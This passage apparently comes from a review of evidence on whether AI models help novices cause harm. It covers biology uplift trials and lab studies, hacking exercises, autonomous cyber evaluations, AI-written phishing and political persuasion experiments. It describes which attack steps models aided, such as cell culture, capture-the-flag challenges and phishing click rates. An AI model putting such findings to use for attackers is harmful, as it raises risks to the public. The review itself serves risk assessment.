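OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a similar approach to biology. To judge whether Astra could help novices create known threats, OpenAI ran four tests of the model's laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier uplift studies in laboratories. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, two of which may now be too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution and notes that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, although thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that scores on these biology tests had fallen slightly.

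One reason for the shift is that a developer that already applies strong safeguards has less to gain from proving that a model needs them. When OpenAI released *ChatGPT agent* in 2025, it applied its safeguards for high biological capability without definitive evidence that the product would help a novice. Formal tests have also become too easy for the models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, criticizes the evaluations for the CB-2 threshold for drifting from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". This is a little harsh on panels that use a written scale, but they do lack a control group.

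### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The table gives each gain as a share of the full scoring scale, which is how Amazon measures gains for its 10% rule.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Written task | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models of summer 2023 | 15 red-team cells | Attack plan | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Answers about biological threats | 9% for experts, 2.5% for students |
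| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Small groups | Attack plan | 38% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Several models of 2025 | 57 novices | Mostly test questions | 12% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pre-release model | 527 people with limited training | Attack plan | At least 10% for radiological; not material elsewhere |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Mythos Preview, compared with Opus 4.6 | 22 PhD-level biologists | Protocol | 13% |

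In these units, the fourfold gain on test questions is about the same size as the improvement in the biologists' protocols, and would barely count as material under Amazon's rule. The ratio was high because the control group scored only 5%. Equal percentages don't mean equal danger, because the scales measure different things, but comparing only the ratios makes the trials look more contradictory than they are.

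The sharpest remaining conflict is between two trials of biological attack planning. Anthropic found a gain of 38% of the scale with Opus 4, and Amazon found no material gain. Both control groups worked without a model, so the baseline is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic's participants had up to two days, while Amazon's had six hours to write a plan from scratch, but the grading may matter more than the time limit. Plans tend to score well on a detailed rubric if they cover many points, which language models are good at, whereas Amazon's experts had to judge whether each stage was accurate and likely to succeed. Consistent with this, every plan in Anthropic's trial had critical failures, whatever its score.

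The evidence on which users benefit most is also inconsistent. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's performance on scientific tasks rose with the user's expertise. But the panel that tested Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where users knew least. This may be because experts get better answers by asking better questions, while novices notice the help more because they knew less to begin with. Testing this would require giving the same task to several groups with different levels of training, with and without the model. Of the trials in the table, only OpenAI's came close, and the model it tested is now several generations old.

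The age of the models limits all these comparisons. On the virology test, novices with 2025 models averaged 27.7%, while GPT-6 Astra alone scored 57.8% in SecureBio's tests, excluding questions it refused. On the human pathogens test, the figures were 41.3% and 65.9%. Novices who copied Astra's answers would far outscore those in the original study, at least on the questions it answered. They wouldn't necessarily write better attack plans, because Amazon's study shows that expert-level output and uplift can be only loosely connected.

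Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on the test conditions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on a third biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison had not. When people are involved, far more can change between trials. The best way to find out how much of the difference comes from the models would be to repeat the same task with each new model, keeping the rubric, time limit and type of participant the same. Anthropic nearly did this with its protocol task for three models in a row before dropping the task.

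## Laboratory work by novices

Participants in a laboratory trial carry out the work as well as plan it, so a mistake leads to a failed experiment instead of a lower mark. Few researchers have run such trials, which can take months and need a laboratory where untrained people can work safely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest so far, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

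### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to detect and block dangerous exchanges. For the internet group, Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. People in this group could read online forums but not post questions, so they could not ask experts for help.

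Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety but not technique. They received only a goal for each task and had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence for producing a harmless virus: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a task in measuring RNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

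| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, Active Site chose completing all three core tasks as its main outcome. Four people with models and five without them did so. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

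Some features of the design make these figures more trustworthy than those of most uplift studies. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples, so the scientists who assessed a sample did not know which group it came from. Active Site lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, but before the researchers knew who had used models, so they could not have picked a mark that favoured one group. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

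The groups differed most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, although here it removed almost the same number from each group.

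These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. They would roughly double in two-sided tests, which can also detect harm. Active Site also tested several tasks separately, which made a striking result more likely to appear by chance. The cell culture finding is promising evidence of uplift, but it needs to be replicated.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

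As with RAND's planning trial, the lack of a significant difference may only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. Active Site's main comparison depends on only nine successes. If two more people with models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the models would have appeared to help slightly. The trial probably would not have detected even a doubling of the odds of success.

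The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models raising it more than two and a half times. It excludes a fivefold increase, the level that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest should worry safety researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

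The specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. The trial does not refute the implied ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval. The implied gain of 15 percentage points fits much less well, because the results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 7 points. The forecasters overestimated how often both groups would succeed, and their error was much larger for the model group.

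Active Site also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which assumes that the effect of AI is similar, though not identical, across tasks and allows for differences in people's skill. It estimates that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

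For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the same analysis estimates it at 1.32 because it treats the better results on other tasks, especially cell culture, as evidence about the tasks at which few people succeeded. This is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way on every task, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA, as the participants' chat transcripts suggest it did. Active Site also chose this analysis only after learning how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

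The model group led on 21 of the 22 smaller steps, all but the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. The same people are counted at every step, and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start can carry through a whole task. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

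AI seems to have been most useful for getting started. People with access to AI models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

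Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that people who relied heavily on the models did no better than people who used them sparingly. The trial only weakly supports this. Heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39), but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit.

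The internet group's results indicate how much novices can do without AI. About one in fifteen completed the core tasks within eight weeks. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, says that experts had previously disagreed about how much novices could do. He also says that the results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but he told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices did produce a virus.

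### How much of the failure came from bad advice

Cloning was the one task at which people with models did worse, and at first most of their failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation with a team from SecureBio and RAND, using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to decide which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and by what method, and they could make both decisions at a computer.

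Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt and that four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose approach could have worked, 12 made the correct product. The original analysis made it seem that 44 people had failed at the bench, because it counted 56 as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA.

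Success at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, about double the 21% under the original coding. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were using an approach that could not have worked, however good their manual skills. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice about which approach to use. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

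Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, in which case 41% overstates the practical skill of the whole group. Also, because people were classified by their last attempt, someone who started with the right approach, carried it out badly and then switched to a wrong one would count as having chosen wrongly, even though poor technique caused the first failure.

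The figures also cover only the people with models. The internet group faced the same decisions without AI advice, and slightly more of them completed the task. To explain why the models gave no uplift in cloning, we would also need to know how often the internet group made the wrong choice. If both groups did so equally often, the models' advice was no better or worse than what people found for themselves.

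According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. They also handle badly written prompts much better, which should especially help novices, who often don't know which details to include in a question. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but we can't tell how much more, because we don't know how participants would have acted on the newer models' answers to their old questions.

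As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with the 16% who did. The effect on the core sequence would have been smaller. Only 18% of the model group completed virus production, so even perfect advice about cloning could not have raised the share who completed all three tasks above 18%.

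### Other laboratory trials

The other published evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

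On the first attempt, three of the five people in the model group succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of five people in the model group passed, compared with one of the four remaining in the internet group. After the second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but its counts add up to two.

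These numbers are too small to establish that the model helped. If it had made no difference, the four first-attempt successes would still have split at least this favourably to the model about a quarter of the time. An expert also offered help to anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, so the results do not show what either group could have done without the expert.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see, expecting untrained people to prefer it to text, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text-based o1 model seemed to fix this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

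The researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a model cannot raise the success rate much if most of the control group succeeds anyway. The Active Site trial shows the opposite risk, that hardly anyone with a model can complete the task either. The Los Alamos researchers' partial remedy is to let participants attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Every participant then provides evidence about every stage, so researchers can see where the model helped.

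The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own laboratory studies but has published only a brief summary of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had no model. Without one, the successes are weak evidence of uplift, since more than half of the people who completed Active Site's core sequence had only the internet.

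The link between use and success also doesn't show that using the model caused the success. People whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions, and determined people may ask more and work harder. AISI has stronger evidence about written work, where non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol.

Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and Torres says that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect DNA sequences. Until there are results from a trial with 2026 models, the evidence about them comes from tests of their answers. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests that AI may help people with advanced biology degrees more than novices, because they might notice the kind of bad advice that misled Active Site's participants. Both trials described here recruited beginners,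 so their results can't show whether this is true.

### Does tacit knowledge protect against misuse?

Many people find the low success rates in laboratory trials reassuring because they think producing a dangerous pathogen takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long practice, usually alongside someone more experienced. On this view, a model's advice cannot replace that practice, so an untrained attacker with an excellent model would still fail in the laboratory. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera defends the central claim that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, and stresses the muscle memory and trained senses that delicate procedures require.

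In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills. Some take days to learn and others take years, so treating them as one barrier overstates how hard it is to learn the ones an attacker would need. They estimate the following learning times.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
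| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills in the last row are an obstacle for novices. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. If they are right, an attacker could succeed without an expert's judgement.

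Defenders of the argument reply that even a standard procedure needs judgement. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that instructions reflect the laboratory they come from, so users elsewhere may have to adapt them to different water, equipment, materials and local expertise. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. When an experiment fails, someone has to work out why and how to fix the next one.

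The table also lists adapting a procedure, at months to years, so both sides agree that it is hard, but they disagree about how much adaptation the easiest harmful project would require. No public trial can settle this, because the answer depends on procedures that researchers cannot safely give to novices.

The claim that people need a mentor is easier to test. Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Most people in the first two groups had teachers, so those figures are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. They show that many people can learn laboratory skills, which is consistent with Olvera's view.

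The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because nobody taught the participants any technique. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult. It depends on keeping the work sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But only 12% of the group managed virus production, so most people were still far from completing the whole sequence after eight weeks of unsupervised practice.

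Whether a model can pass on tacit knowledge depends on the kind. Experts could write some of it down but usually don't, and a model may be able to supply this kind by drawing on scattered sources. A second kind, muscle memory, requires repetition that no explanation can replace. A third exists only in a team whose members have learned to work together. Before the recent dispute, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had eroded parts of the tacit knowledge barrier. The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial fits their view. Watching someone work seems to convey things that text does not. That is a disadvantage for the text chatbots of 2025, but it is also evidence against the idea that people can learn only from a mentor in the room.

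Models may come to do more of this. AISI found that they began to outperform experts in mid-2025 at answering questions about photographs of laboratory problems. But in the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. In the cloning task, for example, about half of those who requested materials ended up working with an approach that could not succeed. But this problem shrinks as models make fewer mistakes. Many of the cloning failures came from decisions made at a computer, which newer models already handle better, so these failures are poor support for the view that tacit knowledge will keep novices out.

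The argument seems strongest for making a real pathogen, or producing it for long enough to turn it into a weapon. Hindustan Times notes that no public experiment has tested whether AI helps people do either. Both would probably draw more on experts' judgement and on teamwork, which take longest to learn. Failure to produce a harmless virus in eight weeks is weak evidence of how long those obstacles would delay a patient group.

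For skills that researchers can safely test, a future trial could add a third group whose members have no AI but can call an experienced scientist. If that group did far better than the group with AI models, the scientist would be providing help that the models cannot. If both groups beat the internet group by about the same margin, a model would be a fair substitute for a remote mentor.

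## Cyberattacks, fraud and persuasion

Researchers can test hacking more completely than laboratory biology, because they can build a practice network and let people carry out a whole attack on it without harming anyone. These tests still differ from real attacks. For example, participants don't risk arrest, and they know that the exercise has a solution.

In fraud and persuasion experiments, the participants are the targets rather than the attackers. Researchers show people different messages, some written by a model, and record who clicks a link, signs a petition or changes their mind. These outcomes are much closer to the harm than an expert's score for a written plan. But the researchers act as the attackers, and they are probably better at using models than most criminals, so the experiments show how well the messages work but don't show whether an ordinary fraudster could have produced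 them.

### Hacking exercises with and without a model

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped 62 of its employees attack computers (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using only the internet, then an hour on a different computer using the internet and an unmoderated version of Llama 3. The researchers divided each attack into four phases and counted how many each person completed.

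The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a 22% increase (from about 1.0 to 1.3 phases per person). The experts completed 6% fewer with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice finished all four phases in either hour.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, describes this as "insignificant uplift". As in the Active Site trial, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show there was no effect. Everyone also worked without the model first, so practice may have raised their second score, while tiredness or a meeting about to start may have lowered it. Giving a random half of the participants the model in the first hour would have balanced these effects. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they can't tell whether the novices' gain came from the model,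 chance or bias in the design.

Most of the novices (71%) said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but participants' opinions of its help barely correlated with how much time they saved (r below 0.2).

The UK's AI Security Institute later commissioned a larger trial to study how AI affects attackers below expert level, about whom there was little evidence. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes this randomised controlled trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

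RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* tested agents built on newer models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stalled. Some of the challenges had been too hard for both novices and fairly technical people using 2025 chatbots.

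This is strong evidence that trials with those chatbots understate what a novice could now do. But the follow-up included no novices, and a beginner might not hand the whole job to the AI, so it doesn't quite show that novices would succeed.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams that had planned to work alongside an AI assistant handed it entire tasks under the pressure of competition. However, participants expected less of AI after using it, because it reasoned badly, invented facts and wrote code that didn't work. Those who knew more about the subject lost more trust in its answers. Novices may therefore be quicker than experts to let an agent take over, which would help them when the agent is right.

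*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice who used an AI agent and compares the novice's results on five challenges with those of 29 people from the previous year's competition. The novice worked with the agent for almost a year, so the comparison can't separate the agent's help from ordinary practice. One person also can't represent novices in general. The study is more useful as a record of how someone learns to use such a tool.

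### Testing the model alone

Much of the evidence about the strongest hacking models comes from tests without human participants. In 2024, the results of such tests were reassuring. Meta ran Llama 3 and three other models as autonomous attackers 85 times in all, and most runs got little further than surveying the network.

By 2026, the AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos Preview performed significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

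Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and distinguished finding flaws in software from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a three-month lead would be a notable jump. But several of the benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw, and one switches off standard security protections, so a high score doesn't mean the model could break into a well-defended company.

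Epoch had no benchmark for finding software flaws that was hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it looked at flaws found in real software. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their products, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may be due to greater spending rather than a more capable model, because the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if organisations had spent as much on searching with them.

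The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms, so it added little to what existing AI tools had found in curl. It might have found far more in code that nobody had checked with such tools.

Epoch's review includes no trial comparing people with and without access to Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how often people with little training could use such a model successfully.

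Some researchers estimate the missing quantities instead of measuring them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates how much AI increases the expected harm from an attack by combining judgements about its separate parts, made by human experts and by language models imitating experts. Existing AI increased the estimated risk in nearly every scenario, most of all in one about phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into revealing information or opening something harmful). For some ransomware attacks, the language models' answers suggested that AI tools would hinder or mislead the attackers. Language models' estimates of how useful language models are provide weak evidence, but researchers can at least test the phishing estimate by sending people harmless imitations of phishing messages.

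### Phishing and its recipients

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment on spear phishing, which tailors the message to the recipient. The researchers compared four kinds of email and counted how many recipients clicked the link.

| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control phishing emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
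| Written and personalised by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person able to edit | 56% |

The last three rows happen to match the human-alone, AI-alone and human-AI conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. An expert who adds AI goes from 54% to 56%, an uplift ratio of 1.04. A fraudster whose own emails are no better than the control ones goes from 12% to 54%, a ratio of 4.5. The model's value therefore depends almost entirely on who is using it, although only the experts' baseline was measured with people acting as attackers without AI. The experts' two-point gain means little, because reliably detecting a difference that small would require nearly 10,000 recipients in each group.

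Even for experts, the model may matter more than a ratio of 1.04 suggests, because it reduces the work involved. The experts' emails were only partly personalised. They described a project spanning several disciplines, to appeal to people with many different research interests. The researchers say that producing even these emails for a large audience would cost far more by hand than with automation. Suppose a fraudster has time to write 100 good emails by hand, but could send 10,000 equally good ones with a model. At a click rate of 54%, clicks would rise from 54 to 5,400, with no uplift in the click rate. Email filters and warnings would stop part of a campaign that large, but an evaluator who reported only click rates would miss the main effect.

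A click on a phishing email doesn't always lead to a loss, because the victim may become suspicious before entering a password or a bank may stop the payment. If AI-written emails attract more clicks from people who later back out, the rise in clicks would overstate the rise in losses.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measures how people rate emails, an outcome further from the harm. Participants rated either emails that a language model had written using information from public social media, or real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. The AI-written emails were rated more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those with more personalisation and those with more credible senders aroused less suspicion (rank correlations of −0.49 and −0.44 respectively). Emails using scare tactics or romantic approaches were among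 the most suspicious types.

Two features of this comparison may have made the AI emails look better than they were. Real phishing emails usually end up in a collection because somebody recognised them as phishing, so the most convincing ones may be missing. The people who rated the AI emails also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing (0.51 against 0.58), a difference that was not statistically significant but could still explain a little of the result. The ratings also can't be converted into click rates, because people asked to judge an email pay more attention than people clearing an inbox.

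In Meta's phishing tests for *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, language models played both the attacker and the victim, in 250 conversations per attacking model. Another model graded the attacker's persuasiveness, and its scores agreed closely with those of four human graders (r = 0.89), which shows that it judged persuasiveness much as they did. But the tests didn't measure whether a real target would have been persuaded, so the researchers describe their results as more approximate than a good study of people.

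### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Persuasion experiments have a similar design, but it is less clear what counts as harm. Someone may change their opinion because of a good argument. Persuasion becomes a concern when someone uses a model to spread falsehoods or to manipulate people on a large scale. An experiment can measure how far opinions move without showing whether the change was harmful.

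The largest effects in these studies come from conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked adults in the UK how far they agreed with political statements before and after they talked to a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further in conversation than with a single written message, making it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a message moved opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

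When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' immediate effect on opinions remained. At that rate, an immediate shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4, so a study that measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would overstate the effect after a month.

The gains of 41% and 52% come from comparing two ways of using AI, so they don't measure uplift over what a propagandist could do without it. Measuring that uplift would require a comparison with human canvassers, paid commenters or professionally written leaflets. As with phishing, a model might be no more persuasive than a skilled person and still make a campaign much larger, because one person can hold only a few conversations at a time.

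*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked either to a model that tried to persuade them or to one that discussed a non-political topic. The first group was 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Signatures are a more direct measure of influence than opinion ratings, since campaigns want people to sign.

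The researchers also found that the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In conditions where people said they had learned more, opinions tended to shift more, but behaviour did not. If this holds up, a developer that ranks models by how far they move opinions could overlook the model that is best at getting people to act.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The second study compared only eight persuasion strategies, and with eight points a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The comparison is also between group averages, so within each group, the people whose opinions changed most might still have been the most likely to sign.

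Both sets of experiments depend on people being willing to talk to the model. According to the petition study, this kind of engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. If only one person in a hundred completes a conversation, a 12.8-point effect among those people becomes an effect of about 0.1 points across the whole population. An effect that small could still matter in a close vote.

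### What incident records can show

Records of real attacks show harm more directly than any of these experiments, but they have no control group. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported its first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets, but mistakes in carrying out the plan probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

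Google inferred that AI was involved from signs in the code, including textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These signs are good evidence that the criminals used a model but much weaker evidence of uplift, because a capable group might have written the same exploit more slowly by hand. Counting such cases would therefore include some with no uplift. It would also miss some real uplift, because criminals who tidy up their code would leave fewer signs.

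Developers' reports on the misuse of their own models can also show what people asked the models to do. Like Google's case, they can establish that a type of attack happens, but not how common it is. To tell whether attacks overall are becoming more common, we need records that don't depend on detecting that an attacker used AI.

### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that organisations that assign ID numbers to software flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks flaws and whether attackers have exploited them, thinks researchers found most of these with the help of AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws.

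The share held steady at 1.4%, but the total grew much larger, so the number of flaws that share represents also rose. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). That is a 54% increase with six weeks of the year left, or an increase of about 76% in the monthly rate.

According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, the share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. If it had stayed at 1.9%, about 1,900 of the 100,000 flaws would have been exploited. So exploitation has risen, but more slowly than discovery.

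Other organisations' counts also rose, by varying amounts. Woollacott (2026) reports Google's figures in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives those of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

| Who counted | Exploited flaws in 2025 | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Rise in monthly rate |
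|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | About 76% |
| Google | 10.5 a month | 18 a month, January to August | 71% |
| CISA | 245 | 283 by early November | Just over a third |

The lists differ partly because they require different evidence. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only 12 of which CISA had listed. None of the lists measures the number of victims. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) points out that CISA's list counts distinct flaws, not attacks, and that attackers reuse the same flaw against many organisations. Damage and the number of listed flaws could therefore each grow without the other.

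If VulnCheck's list had kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would have gained about 770 flaws by mid-November. It gained roughly 590 more than that. AI might account for none of these extra flaws, all of them, or even more than 590 if exploitation would otherwise have fallen.

AI could have contributed by finding flaws that attackers then learned about. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, so those 14 would be less than 3% of the total. Many AI-assisted discoveries probably aren't credited as such, but the known ones can explain only a small part of the exploitation in that period.

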